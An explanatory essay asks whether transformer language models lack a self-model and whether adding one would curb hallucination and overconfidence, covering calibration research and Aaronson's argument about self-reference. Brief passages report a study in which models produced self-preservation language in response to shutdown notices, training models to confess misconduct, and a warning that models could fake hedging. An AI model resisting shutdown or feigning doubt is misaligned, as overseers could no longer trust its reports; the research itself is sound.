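# Do transformer language models lack a self-model, and would adding one stop them hallucinating?

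## What a self-referential component would be, and the failures it is meant to explain

A large language model is a program that takes some text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, most of which use the transformer, a neural-network design that researchers published in 2017 for machine translation. They write fluently on almost any subject, but they also invent facts, sound more confident than their accuracy justifies, and answer questions they should decline.

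One explanation of these errors is that nothing in a transformer represents the model itself, so nothing in it can keep track of what the model knows. Opponents reply that nobody needed to build self-reference in, that the errors have other causes, or that no serious researcher holds the view under attack. Much of the disagreement is about what a transformer contains and about the phrase "self-referential component", which can mean at least four things.

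### How a transformer gets from a text to the next word

Suppose someone types "Who wrote The Origin of Species?" into a chat window. The software puts a system prompt (a standing instruction from the developer, usually hidden from the user) before the question and cuts the whole string into tokens, which are words or parts of words. Most English words make one token. Words in other languages tend to need more. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), gives the example of the German title of one of Einstein's papers, whose 12 words make 27 tokens. Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and that number selects a row in a large table. The row, called the token's embedding, is a list of perhaps 768 or 1,024 numbers that serves as the network's initial representation of the token's meaning. In the simplest designs, the network adds a second list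 that encodes the token's position in the text.

These lists then pass through a stack of layers, 12 of them in a small model and 96 or more in a large one. A layer does not replace the list it receives. It computes two updates and adds them on, as a formula in *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) makes plain:

h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention update + feedforward update

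Here h(ℓ) is the list of numbers at one position in the text after layer ℓ.

The attention update brings in information from other positions, and it is the only step that does. In an earlier draft of the textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) illustrate it with the sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired." When the network reaches "it", the word could still stand for the chicken or the road, so a useful representation of "it" should draw on both. To arrange this, the layer multiplies the list at each position by three learned matrices and gets three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Comparing the query at "it" with the key at every position so far gives a set of scores:

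score(i, j) = (query i · key j) / √d

The dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and d is the length of each list. The softmax function turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The attention output is essentially the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. A layer runs many such comparisons side by side, each with its own matrices. The feedforward update is simpler, because a small network computes it separately at each position, without input from the neighbouring tokens.

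After the last layer, a final matrix converts the list at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns those scores into probabilities. In the textbook's example, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that". The software picks the most likely token or, with some randomness, a less likely one, then appends it to the text and runs the network again. Once "all" is added, the probability of "the" rises to .77. In the chat window, "Charles" appears, then "Darwin", and so on until the network produces a marker that ends the response. The network's output becomes part of its input, a loop that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *LLMs and self-referentiality*, sets aside as mere feedback.

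These probabilities are about wording. After the question on Darwin's book, the model assigns some probability to "Charles" and some to "The", as in "The author was Charles Darwin". The probability is split because the answer can start in two ways, not because there is doubt about who wrote the book. Estimating confidence in a fact from token probabilities therefore takes a further step, and the choice of step affects nearly every measurement in this debate.

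### Weights, activations and training

A transformer contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. The weights are the entries of those matrices, and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them. The activations are the intermediate results that the network computes for a particular text, such as the lists h(ℓ) at each position. A conversation changes the activations but not the weights. As Jurafsky and Martin point out, whatever a model picks up from a prompt is lost when the conversation ends.

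In pretraining, developers feed the network billions or trillions of tokens of text, mostly from the web, and have it predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights to make the token that actually came next more probable, whether or not the text is true.

Post-training starts from the pretrained network. Instruction tuning keeps the next-token objective but uses a collection of instructions with suitable replies, and the algorithm corrects the network only on the replies. Preference alignment uses pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected, and makes responses like the preferred one more probable. In one pair that the textbook adapts from a public dataset, the preferred response to a question about what malaria is quotes a health agency, and the rejected one is an admission of not knowing. A last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable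 rewards, gives the network problems with checkable answers, typically in mathematics, and rewards correct responses. None of these recipes, in their standard form, requires the network to predict anything about itself. A developer can add such a task, because a network's prediction of whether it will answer a question correctly can also be checked.

### What the parts list settles and what it leaves open

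The transformer architecture has no module for the self. Jurafsky and Martin list three major components: the input encoding that turns tokens into lists of numbers, the stack of layers, and the "language modeling head" that turns the final list into probabilities. The "self" in "self-attention", the usual name for the attention step, refers to the text rather than the model, because tokens in a sequence draw on other tokens in the same sequence.

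The list has also changed little. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Raschka (2025) reviewed the published designs of open models from GPT-2 (2019) onwards and remarked on how structurally similar they still are. Designers have changed how the network encodes position, reduced the memory attention uses, moved the normalization steps, and split the feedforward network into many "experts", of which only a few run for each token. These changes all concern efficiency, capacity and stability in training. Closed models are harder to check because their makers keep the weights private, though Jurafsky and Martin (2026) put GPT and Claude in the same left-to-right family as the open Llama.

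A transformer language model's input is a sequence of tokens, which does not include the model's weights. The model uses its weights to process the tokens, but it cannot read them as it can go back over a user's question. Its output about itself has to draw on something else, which may be the system prompt or whatever training left in the weights, including what came from a good deal of text about language models.

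A self-referential component may also represent the network's activations. Each layer takes as input what the layers below it computed, and attention at a later token uses results from earlier tokens. Later steps therefore have access to some trace of the network's earlier processing. Only experiments can show whether training has led networks to use that trace, so whether they lack a self-model remains an open question.

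The lack of a labelled part is weak evidence that a function is missing. None of the three components is a parser, and nobody programs one in. Yet interpretability studies, which examine what a network's activations encode, have found that language models implicitly represent the syntactic structure of sentences, as Jurafsky and Martin report. The lack of a labelled self-model is still some evidence, because grammar helps predict the next word on every line of the training text, and it is much less obvious how often an estimate of one's own ignorance would help.

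### Four meanings of "self-referential component"

Aaronson has built-in self-reference in mind when he writes that nobody had to put anything about self-reference into the networks, the hardware or the training. This is self-reference by design: a part of the architecture or training whose purpose is to make the system take itself as an object. A module that received the network's own weights and produced a description of them would qualify, and so would a training objective that scored the network on predicting its own behaviour. Reading the blueprint is enough to find out whether a system has one. (Aaronson makes an exception for system prompts that tell a model its role, which he does not think intelligent behaviour needs.)

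A learned self-model, by contrast, is information inside the system about its own knowledge, abilities or states that the system uses in what it does. It may have arisen in training without anyone intending it. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that takes the network's activations as input, to tell whether an answer is right. If the probe succeeds, the network contains that information, but this doesn't show that the network uses it, as a self-model requires.

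*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) defines self-modelling by behaviour alone, which is easier to observe than what a system contains. A model succeeds when its answers about its own behaviour match that behaviour. In one test, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly answered 623 to a school arithmetic problem. Adding a short misleading statement changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten trials for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini. When asked separately whether the addition would change its answer, each model said no. A yes would have counted as a success however the model arrived at it, even through general knowledge of how language models react to misleading statements.

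Privileged access is knowledge of one's own states that an outsider could not have, even with all the same inputs and outputs. The standard example is a person's report of a headache. For a language model, the natural test is to give a second model a full record of the first one's behaviour and compare how well each predicts that behaviour. If the second model does just as well, the first has shown no privileged access. Zeng and colleagues treat this as a separate question from their own and do not try to establish such access.

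The last meaning comes from psychology, where metacognition is thinking about one's own thinking. Since Nelson and Narens (1990), researchers have divided it into monitoring, which estimates whether one's answer or knowledge is right, and control, which acts on that estimate by hedging, declining to answer or looking something up. In this sense, the "component" includes both monitoring and control. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) describes the two as a loop and adds that the field has no clear definition of metacognition for language models. *MIRROR* (2026), a benchmark for language models, treats the gap between monitoring and control as critical and includes an experiment on whether self-knowledge guides action.

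A system can have any one of these without some of the others. A network that receives its own weights as input would have built-in self-reference, but it might learn to ignore them. A model that calls a calculator for long multiplication because it learned from its training text that language models are bad at it has a modest self-model. It has no privileged access, since any reader of the same text could have learned the same thing. A model whose activations separate its right answers from its wrong ones, but which answers everything in the same confident tone, has information it could use for monitoring but no control. A chatbot that refuses every medical question under a fixed rule has a sort of control without monitoring. Evidence about one meaning therefore applies to another only with further argument, and people often misunderstand each other because they leave that argument out.

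### Hallucination, overconfidence and the knowledge boundary

A hallucination is a fluent, false statement presented as fact. The textbook use of the word stresses invention, such as made-up people or events, but a wrong date counts too. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, focus on simple questions about obscure things, such as which US television station first showed the Canadian series *To Serve and Protect*. They want to reserve the word for confident errors and treat a wrong answer with a suitable hedge as a hypothesis. Under their definition, a model can hallucinate less by expressing doubt in the right places, whereas if every error counted, it would have to know more or answer less.

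A model is overconfident when its stated confidence exceeds the share of its answers that are right. Overconfidence is a property of a set of answers rather than of any single one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence doesn't show that the 90% was too high, because one in ten such answers should be wrong.

The knowledge boundary separates the questions a model can answer reliably from those it cannot. A model can misjudge this boundary by answering questions beyond it or by declining questions it would have got right. Yona and colleagues distinguish moving the boundary from being aware of it, a difference that some invented figures illustrate. Suppose one model can correctly answer 60 out of 100 questions but attempts them all, making 40 errors. A larger model can correctly answer 80 and also attempts them all, making 20 errors. It makes half as many errors but is no better at judging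 which questions it can answer. A third model can correctly answer only 60, but it declines the other 40 and makes no errors. Yona and colleagues argue that most gains in factual accuracy so far, for models without search tools, have come from moving the boundary, as in the larger model.

### Calibration and discrimination

A model that gives 100 answers, states 90% confidence in each, and gets 70 right is overconfident by 20 percentage points. It could correct this by knowing only its average score and stating 70% every time. It would then be perfectly calibrated, because its confidence would match its accuracy. But nobody could use that figure to find the 30 wrong answers, because it would be the same for all 100. The model would still have no discrimination, which is the tendency to give higher confidence to right answers than to wrong ones.

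Discrimination can also improve while calibration gets worse. Suppose the model states 95% on each of the 70 right answers and 85% on each of the 30 wrong ones. Its average confidence is 92%, so it is now overconfident by 22 points, more than at the start. But its discrimination is perfect, so a user who discarded every answer below 90% would be left with no errors.

The usual measure of discrimination is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. A score of 1.0 is perfect and 0.5 is chance level. The model that always gives 70% confidence scores 0.5, and the one that gives 95% or 85% scores 1.0.

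Yona and colleagues collected published AUROC values for realistic factual questions and found them mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They also simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time and has an AUROC of 0.71, withholding its least confident answers until the error rate fell to 5%. This meant withholding 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75 it gets right in every hundred. With an AUROC of 0.85 the loss is still about 28%, and it drops below 5% only at around 0.95. Getting a model to stay silent exactly when it is wrong is harder than calibrating it.

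Results also depend on how researchers measure confidence. They can ask the model for a number, compute one from the probabilities of the answer's tokens, or ask the same question many times and count how often the answers agree. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) summarizes earlier studies as finding that large models are reasonably well calibrated in aggregate, but that their stated confidence tends to be too high and a poor guide to whether a particular answer is correct. It adds that methods based on repeated sampling do better. A model may therefore contain a better estimate than the one it states, so overconfident statements do not prove that its activations lack information about whether it is right.

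### The three claims in dispute

The view that language models hallucinate because they have no self-model requires three claims if it is also meant to support a remedy, though its defenders often argue for it as a single claim.

1. The component is absent. If that means a built-in module, the published designs largely bear it out. If it means a learned self-model, privileged access or monitoring joined to control, then no diagram can decide it, and one has to test trained models.
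2. Its absence causes the failures. This could be false even if the component is missing, because models might go wrong for other reasons, such as facts they never learned or training that rewards a guess over an admission of ignorance.
3. Adding it would remove the failures. This could be true even if its absence did not cause them, much as a spell-checker removes typing errors that no missing spell-checker produced. It could also be false even if the absence is a real cause, so long as it is one cause among several.

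## The case that transformers lack a self-model and fail because of it

In September 2026, a commenter on a programmers' forum replied to Aaronson's post that models' lack of self-reference is a core problem behind many of their faults, and that hallucination is "exactly this". The commenter argued that models do not know the scope of their own knowledge, so they are more likely to give a false answer to a question outside it. In the commenter's view, people rarely notice this in everyday use because the models know so much and because the software around them can run a search and add the results to the prompt. The commenter thought the remaining errors generally had the same cause.

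Researchers have published several versions of this idea. They disagree about what transformers lack, and some are describing something other than a self-model.

### The argument step by step

Spelled out in full, the three claims in dispute become five premises.

1. No part of a transformer has the job of estimating what the model knows or whether its answer is right.
2. Training has not produced a working substitute for that part.
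3. Without such an estimate, a model cannot vary its answers or its tone with what it knows.
4. Most hallucinations and most misplaced confidence arise for that reason.
5. A component that supplied the estimate would remove most of them.

The published designs support the first premise. The third is close to true by definition, since a model needs some information about what it knows to match its answers to its knowledge. The other three are harder to establish.

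The best reason to doubt that ordinary training produces a substitute for a self-model is what Yona and colleagues call the bootstrapping paradox. Suppose developers write example replies to teach a model when to admit ignorance. Whether "I don't know" is the right reply to a question about a minor painter depends on which model is answering, and it can change as that model learns more. An example that says "I don't know" trains a model that knows the answer to claim ignorance, while an example that gives the answer trains a model that doesn't know it to respond as if it did.

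Pretraining has much the same problem, because the confidence expressed in a web page reflects its author's knowledge. Whoever wrote an encyclopedia entry had presumably looked up a date that the model may have to guess. No fixed collection of text can show where a particular model's knowledge ends, so the training process has to include some test of that model. This is a strong argument for self-reference in training but a weaker one for a new module, since developers could test the model first and write the example replies to fit the results.

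### No monitor inside the network

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) make the most sweeping version of this case in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*. They compare human judgment with text generation at seven stages. At the sixth, people detect errors in their own answers, estimate their confidence and sometimes withhold judgment. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write that language models "lack metacognition entirely". They argue that a model has no internal monitor for any of this, and that when it outputs "I'm not sure", the phrase is just another likely string of words. They also argue that hallucination is unavoidable because a model must always output something.

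They support this by describing text generation as a random walk, in which the network draws each next token w from its probabilities P(w | c), given the text so far, c. True and false continuations come from the same distribution, so nothing inside the model distinguishes them. A larger model has better probabilities but generates text the same way.

The description is accurate but too general to show that a monitor is missing. It fits any system that writes one token at a time with some randomness, including one that consulted a perfect encyclopedia before setting each probability. P(w | c) describes the network's output and doesn't specify whether the computation behind it includes an estimate of reliability. The point about compulsory output is weak in a similar way, because the tokens a transformer has to produce can spell out "I don't know".

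Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) make a more specific argument in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They point out that a transformer's later layers send no feedback to earlier ones, and that the network predicts one token ahead without explicit planning. They find it unsurprising that such a system struggles with metacognition, which involves reflecting on one's thoughts and finding ways to regulate them.

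Transformers do have the restriction this argument describes. If the last few layers compute something like doubt about an answer, the first few cannot use it. When the network processes the next token, its late layers can pick up that doubt through attention, but its early layers receive nothing from the late ones except the token they led to. How much this limits the model is an empirical question. Johnson and colleagues grant the best models a rudimentary metacognition and write only that changes to prompting and architecture "may be required". They suggest, among other things, checkpoints at chosen layers that measure uncertainty and pause the answer when confidence falls too low, reliability tags on training data, and a separate module that audits the output.

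*Cognitive Mapping of Learning by Thinking Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to make the monitor separate from the model. When a model reviews its own answer, the same weights produce both the answer and the review, so both have the same blind spots. A model that has learned a wrong date will check its answer against that same wrong date, and further rounds of review may only raise its confidence. This argument is convincing for errors stored in the weights, but less so for slips that a second attempt would not repeat. However, the separate monitor need not be a self-model. A second model trained on different data, or a search engine, could catch the wrong date without representing the first model.

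### No grounding, and no memory of sources

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*, attribute hallucination to the transformer's design as a whole. They call transformers coherence engines. Generation always adds another token, attention makes each token fit the others, pretraining rewards resemblance to human text, and fine-tuning favours complete answers over refusals, but none of these steps checks whether the text is true. Drawing on the philosopher Martin Heidegger, they argue that human understanding rests on lived time, mood and practical concern, which rule out some continuations before anyone considers them. In their view, transformers lack this grounding because their tokens relate only to other tokens.

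Ackermann and Emanuilov distinguish two kinds of hallucination on this basis. An ontological hallucination violates the structure of the world people live in. Asked how learning about celestial motion from Galileo shaped Aristotle's philosophy, a model may explain the influence at length, although it often gives the right dates for both men when asked directly. Ackermann and Emanuilov concede that newer models are less likely to make this mistake, which they attribute to added filters. A residual reasoning hallucination occurs when a model imitates inference by recycling traces of human reasoning. The model can explain that heat melts ice, a common pattern in text, but may fail to connect coffee spilled on a remote control with a television that won't turn on.

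The Aristotle example fits the claim about self-models poorly. The model has both dates and doesn't use them, so it needs to check one fact about the world against another. A representation of itself would help only if it prompted that check. Ackermann and Emanuilov find that grounding in the world is missing, and do not say that a self-model is.

Their evidence is thin for so strong a conclusion. They present seven outputs from GPT-4, each chosen to illustrate one of Heidegger's categories. In one, GPT-4 credits Marie Curie with discovering nuclear fission in 1950, 16 years after her death. They also gave 12 models a shutdown notice in three forms, with ten trials per model for each form: alone, after a fictional history of reasoning, and after a reminder that the model has no self, goals or continuity. The fictional history increased self-preservation language in ten of the 12 models, and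 the reminder reduced it in most.

This shows that context affects how models write about being shut down. It can't show that a missing component causes factual errors, because all 12 models were transformers and none had a component added. If a reminder in the prompt is enough to suppress the behaviour, that is also weak evidence against needing a new architecture. A better test would check their prediction that errors cluster where a prompt depends on time, mood or the practical use of objects. They list benchmarks that could test this but have not run them.

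They propose a "truth-constrained" architecture that could verify, defer or abstain as well as continue the text. It would represent the order of events, causes and the uses of objects to exclude impossible continuations, and its training would reward withholding an answer when grounding is absent. They offer this as a direction for research and have not built it. The proposal reintroduces something like a self-model, because the system would have to detect that it lacks grounding in order to withhold an answer for that reason.

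Park (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, attributes hallucination more specifically to a lack of metacognition, which includes keeping track of where one's knowledge came from. People do this with explicit memory, which depends on the hippocampus and can store an event after a single exposure. For example, someone may remember reading a date in a textbook, or remember never having studied the period. Language models learn by small corrections over many examples, which Park compares to forming a habit. They keep no record of the episode in which they learned a fact.

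Park therefore specifies a memory module:

(E, M) → (ΔM, Y)

E is the list of numbers the network currently holds, M is the state of the memory, ΔM is the change to be stored, and Y is what the memory returns. The module turns E into a sparse index, a list that is mostly zeros, and strengthens the links between entries that are active together, so that part of a stored pattern can retrieve the whole. The module must also store a new item immediately, keep similar items apart, and weaken some old links to make room.

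None of Park's eight requirements covers the source or reliability of a memory, although these are what is missing according to the diagnosis. Park does not specify what information the module should receive. A module that met all eight requirements could store a false statement perfectly and return it with no sign of where it came from.

### A weak signal instead of a missing part

Yona and colleagues make the moderate case in another position paper at ICML 2026. They agree that models are bad at telling what they know from what they don't, but they do not say that models lack the ability. They argue that models can usably estimate how often they are wrong but have only a weak ability to tell which answers are wrong.

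Yona and colleagues cite several findings besides the published discrimination scores. Probes that pick out true statements in one dataset often fail on another, and models give some false answers with high internal confidence. Joglekar and colleagues trained models to confess misconduct, which worked for deliberate violations but not for hallucinations. Yona and colleagues infer that training cannot make a model report errors that it does not represent. They also plotted the scores of leading models on SimpleQA Verified, a set of short factual questions, and found that no model attempted most of the questions while making few errors. Most models attempted nearly every question and made many errors, while those with fewer errors refused many questions, including some they could have answered.

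The confession result is their closest evidence that some of the information is missing from the network rather than just unused. But it concerns only particular errors, and a model may have good warning of others.

Yona and colleagues blame training more than architecture. Pretraining text rarely expresses doubt, and post-training seems to damage an existing signal. Training for long reasoning rewards finishing an answer over abstaining. They also conjecture a basic limit on discrimination, but they do not trace it to a missing component. Some of the proofs they cite for this limit apply to any computable model, including one with a self-model.

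Yona and colleagues ask for "faithful uncertainty", meaning that the doubt a model expresses should match how likely it is to give a conflicting answer if asked again. If a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and 60 are right, abstaining on all of them avoids 40 errors but loses the 60 right answers. Giving them all with a suitable hedge keeps the right answers and warns the user that each could be wrong. This requires the model's words to match its own state, which they consider easier than making them match the facts. Errors made with real confidence would remain, and only more knowledge would reduce those. Yona and colleagues also warn that a model could learn to fake the hedging, for instance by expressing doubt whenever a question mentions something rare.

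They disagree with the forum commenter about search. A search engine supplies facts, but the model still has to determine when to search and whether to rely on the result over what it has learned, and current search agents tend to search too often. The success of search is also poor evidence for the commenter's diagnosis, because search would help even a model that could identify exactly which facts it lacked.

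None of these writers disputes that transformers come without a built-in monitor. They part ways on the other premises.

| Version | Has training left a substitute? | Does its absence cause the errors? | Would a new component help? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forum commenter | No | Yes | Not stated |
| Quattrociocchi and colleagues | No | Yes, alongside six other differences from people | Search, tools and added memory only make answers more convincing |
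| Ackermann and Emanuilov | No | The deeper cause is a lack of grounding | Yes, as part of a new architecture |
| Park | No | Yes | Yes, a memory module |
| Johnson and colleagues | A rudimentary one | In part | Possibly |
| Yona and colleagues | A weak one | In part, and training makes it worse | They propose no specific module |

One can also support giving transformers a self-model without accepting that they lack one and fail because of it. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) attributes overconfidence partly to training and evaluation that reward always giving an answer, but still recommends equipping models with metacognitive monitoring.

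### From unnoticed errors to a missing part

Models' failure to detect their own errors is well documented. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* describes work by Prasad and Nguyen, who tested models in debates and other long exchanges. The models' confidence started too high and rose during the exchange, and opposing sides could both be highly confident when at most one could be right. Those who make the stronger versions of the argument infer from such behaviour that nothing in the model detects its errors.

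An unnoticed error does not by itself show that a system lacks metacognition. People often misremember names and dates without noticing, and nobody concludes that they have no metacognition. The monitor may be missing, but it may also be weak, nothing may act on its output, or the error may be one it could not have caught, such as a falsehood repeated in many reliable-looking sources.

Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, show how easily these cases are confused. They call metacognitive monitoring an "architectural gap" in AI agents, which are language models that work in a loop with tools, memory and plans. But they also cite evidence that the models inside such agents carry signals about their own reliability and fail to act on them. If so, the agent mainly lacks control. They recommend adding a layer above the loop with both a monitor and a controller, which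 could leave the transformer unchanged.

Scholten, Rebholz and Hütter (2024), in *Metacognitive Myopia in Large Language Models*, make a different jump. They write that neural networks lack monitoring and control, and they stress that nobody designed language models to monitor their own output. But they define monitoring as a system's capacity to represent features relevant to the reliability of its outputs, and a network could acquire that capacity in training without anyone designing it. (Their main subject is social and statistical bias, which they trace to models treating everything in their training text as true.)

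The published discrimination scores also count against the complete absence of a self-model, because they are well above chance. Researchers obtained some of those scores by sampling many answers and comparing them, so they don't prove that the network represents its own reliability. They do show that its probabilities tend to differ when it is wrong, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nothing internal separates true continuations from false ones. Ji-An and Xiong (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, go further and report that models can learn to report and control some of their activations. *Automatic Minds* (2025), which compares language models to people under hypnosis, concludes that the problem is "less a complete architectural absence" than a lack of reliable, controllable self-evaluation.

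Park defends the inference from failure to absence most openly, in the case of explicit memory. When a model fails a problem that needs the same knowledge it has just used in a similar one, Park takes this to indicate that explicit processing is missing. Park argues that later success proves nothing, because companies collect the failures and train on them. Park is right that success would not be proof, but if failure makes absence more likely, success must make it at least slightly less likely. An argument that counts only the failures will reach the same conclusion whatever the models do. Park also suggests a fairer test, which is to keep all multiplication problems out of the training data and see whether the model can multiply after learning addition and the definition of multiplication.

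The claim about self-models also needs tests that could support or undermine it. It would be strongly supported if models' confidence, however researchers measured it, predicted their errors no better than chance, and if training that rewarded accurate confidence didn't change that.

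## The case that self-reference did not have to be built in

Scott Aaronson accepts that nobody built self-representation into transformers, but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from it. When he was young, he took from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach* the idea that self-reference would be central to intelligence, and therefore to AI. The physicist Roger Penrose also thought self-reference was crucial, but concluded that no computer program could ever do what the human mind does. Aaronson argues in his post of 1 September 2026 that events have refuted both Hofstadter and Penrose.

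Aaronson writes that by 2026 people had built AIs that outperform most humans on nearly any intellectual task with a clear standard of success, without building in self-reference anywhere. He doesn't count system prompts, or feeding output back in as input, as exceptions. The models can still discuss themselves, and Gödel's theorem, better than most people can. He considers this ability a by-product of the same pretraining that lets them discuss Pokémon and plate tectonics.

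One system that converses intelligently without explicit self-reference is enough to show that intelligent conversation doesn't require it. But Aaronson's post doesn't discuss hallucination or overconfidence, and a system can converse brilliantly while misjudging what it knows. The forum commenter could accept Aaronson's conclusion and still blame hallucination on missing self-reference.

Aaronson also allows that training might produce one of Hofstadter's "strange loops" without anyone designing it, though he doubts that people who didn't grow up reading Hofstadter's book would find this a useful way to think about language models. He considers consciousness as mysterious as ever and thinks it may, for all anyone knows, have something to do with self-reference.

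### Prediction and compression

Aaronson thinks three old ideas have held up well: that intelligence is about prediction, that prediction is about compression, and that compression is about finding better upper bounds on Kolmogorov complexity. The Kolmogorov complexity of a text is the length of the shortest program that prints it. A language model helps to bound it because anyone who has the model can store likely text in little space. A token that the model gives probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits. In the textbook's example, "So long and thanks for", the continuation "all" has a probability of .44 and takes 1.2 bits, while "that", at .08, takes 3.6. The total for a whole text, plus the length of a program containing the model, is an upper bound on the text's complexity. Pretraining adjusts the weights to reduce the number of bits the text takes, so a network that learns to predict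 is also learning to compress.

This objective doesn't refer to the network, but it rewards probabilities that reflect the network's uncertainty. If a network has no information favoring any of ten possible dates, its average loss is lowest when it spreads its probability over all ten, and it needs no separate part to do so.

A commenter on the forum called the compression view vacuous, because one can describe any successful method as compression without learning how it works. The complaint is fair when applied to self-models, since a low bit count shows that a network predicts well but not whether it uses a self-model to do so.

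### Universal computers and programs that print themselves

Aaronson compares language models with computers to explain why self-reference should arise without being built in. A universal computer can, with the right program and enough memory, carry out any computation that any other computer can. Engineers building one have to give it a rich enough instruction set. They don't add a feature for self-reference, yet the machine can run programs that take their own code as input. He makes the same point about the standard axioms of set theory, which can prove theorems about themselves although nobody designed them to. He adds that the most famous uses of self-reference were to prove that something is impossible, such as an algorithm that can tell whether any given program will ever halt.

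The mathematics also contains a positive result that supports him. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved what is now called the recursion theorem. In plain words, whatever a program could do if someone handed it its own code, some program can do without being handed anything. More exactly, for any computable procedure Q that takes a program's code and an input, there is a program p such that, for every input y,

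p(y) = Q(p, y)

On the right, p stands for the program's code. If Q simply prints the code it receives, then p is a program that prints itself. Programmers call this a quine, and here is one in the language Python:

`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part before the second semicolon stores a template of the whole program under the name c. The last part fills the gap marked %r with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result. (The doubled percent sign prints as a single one.) The program never opens its own file. It works because it contains a description of itself and uses that description twice, as the template and as the text that fills the gap.

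A programming language could have a built-in command that lets any program read its own code. A universal language without that command could still compute everything the first language can, because it can run an interpreter for it. Built-in self-reference may make some programs easier to write, but it adds no computing power, so the theory clearly supports Aaronson on this point.

Language models can also literally be universal computers. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, proved this for Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro without changing its weights. They had the model read a few symbols at the front of a string, write one or two at the end, then move one place along and repeat. A machine that works this way with a table of 2,027 rules can imitate a universal Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a general-purpose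 computer. They then wrote a single system prompt that got Gemini to apply all 2,027 rules correctly.

The proof depends on the two things Aaronson excludes, a system prompt and output fed back as input. One pass through a transformer uses a fixed number of layers, so it can do only a limited amount of computation. Universality requires unlimited time and memory, which the transformer gets only by making repeated passes over a growing string. Aaronson can still deny that this loop is self-referential, but without it a transformer isn't universal in the sense he borrows from computing.

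### Where the comparison with computers breaks down

A quine describes itself accurately because its author wrote it to do so. Kleene's theorem guarantees that self-describing programs exist, but not that any particular program is one. Most programs that run on universal computers never refer to themselves. Training selects one network from a vast number of possible ones, based on how well it predicts text rather than how accurately it describes itself.

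A computer can run a program on its own code because code and data are both stored as symbols in memory. A transformer keeps its weights separate from its input. Llama 3.1 405B can read about 128,000 tokens at once, far too few to list its 405 billion weights. An AI agent with access to its weights file could open it, but would need interpretability tools to learn much from it. The Gemini proof doesn't solve this problem, because a quine running on the simulated Turing machine would print its own code without revealing anything about Gemini's weights.

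A program with a perfect copy of its own code may still be unable to predict what it will do. Rice's theorem, a generalization of the halting result, shows that no algorithm can determine from the code of any given program whether that program's behaviour has a particular property, unless all programs have the property or none do. This limit does not apply to a language model with a cap on the length of its answers, since one can always run it and observe the result. But an outsider could learn about the model's behaviour this way just as well.

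Aaronson's comparison also shifts from one kind of universality to another. A computer can compute anything computable, whereas a language model, as he puts it, can talk about anything in the "discourse universe" of its training. If a model's talk about itself comes from its training text, it should be about as good as what that text says about the model. Pretraining text describes earlier models, because the new one doesn't exist when developers collect the text. A model should therefore be fluent and often right about language models in general, but less reliable about itself.

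*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) provides some evidence on both the by-product claim and the accuracy of what models write about themselves. The experiment used eight pairs of small open models, each consisting of a base model, which had only been pretrained, and its instruction-tuned version. Maczan gave them prompts that invite self-reference, such as a request to describe what is happening computationally as they respond. A judge model then scored each response from 0 to 2 for how strongly it referred to the model that wrote it.

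| Condition | Self-reference score | Responses denying or limiting inner experience or abilities | Responses asserting an inner life |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model | 0.72 | 12% | 5.5% |
| Tuned model, plain text | 1.27 | 36% | 15% |
| Tuned model, chat format | 1.90 | 53% | 1% |

The base models' score fits Aaronson's claim that pretraining alone produces some talk about oneself, though these models probably learned from web pages containing chatbot output they could copy. The score more than doubles with instruction tuning and the chat template, the markers that show the model whose turn it is. Developers commonly train chat models to introduce themselves as AI, which builds in a modest form of self-reference. Aaronson could reply, as he does about system prompts, that intelligent behaviour doesn't need this training.

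The last two columns give reason not to take such descriptions at face value. The tuned models had the same weights in both formats, but without the chat markers they were much more likely to write about feelings. When asked what it feels like to be itself, Gemma 2 9B denied having any feelings with the chat markers and wrote of "a ceaseless river of data" without them. Maczan also added a fixed pattern to the activations of three of the models, which raised the share of disclaimers by an average of 21 percentage points. None of the models had more than nine billion weights, and larger ones may be more consistent. Most of the prompts were about the models' nature, so the results provide little evidence about whether a model can distinguish dates it would get right from dates it would get wrong.

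### Does a model that rereads its own output refer to itself?

Several people on the forum thought Aaronson had dismissed the output loop too quickly. One commenter considered evaluating a text again after adding a word to it the essence of a strange loop, and so was not surprised that some representation of the self would emerge. A participant in an online discussion, *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, suggested half in jest that the loops in human neurons can't be that great, since people gain so much from writing down their thoughts and rereading them.

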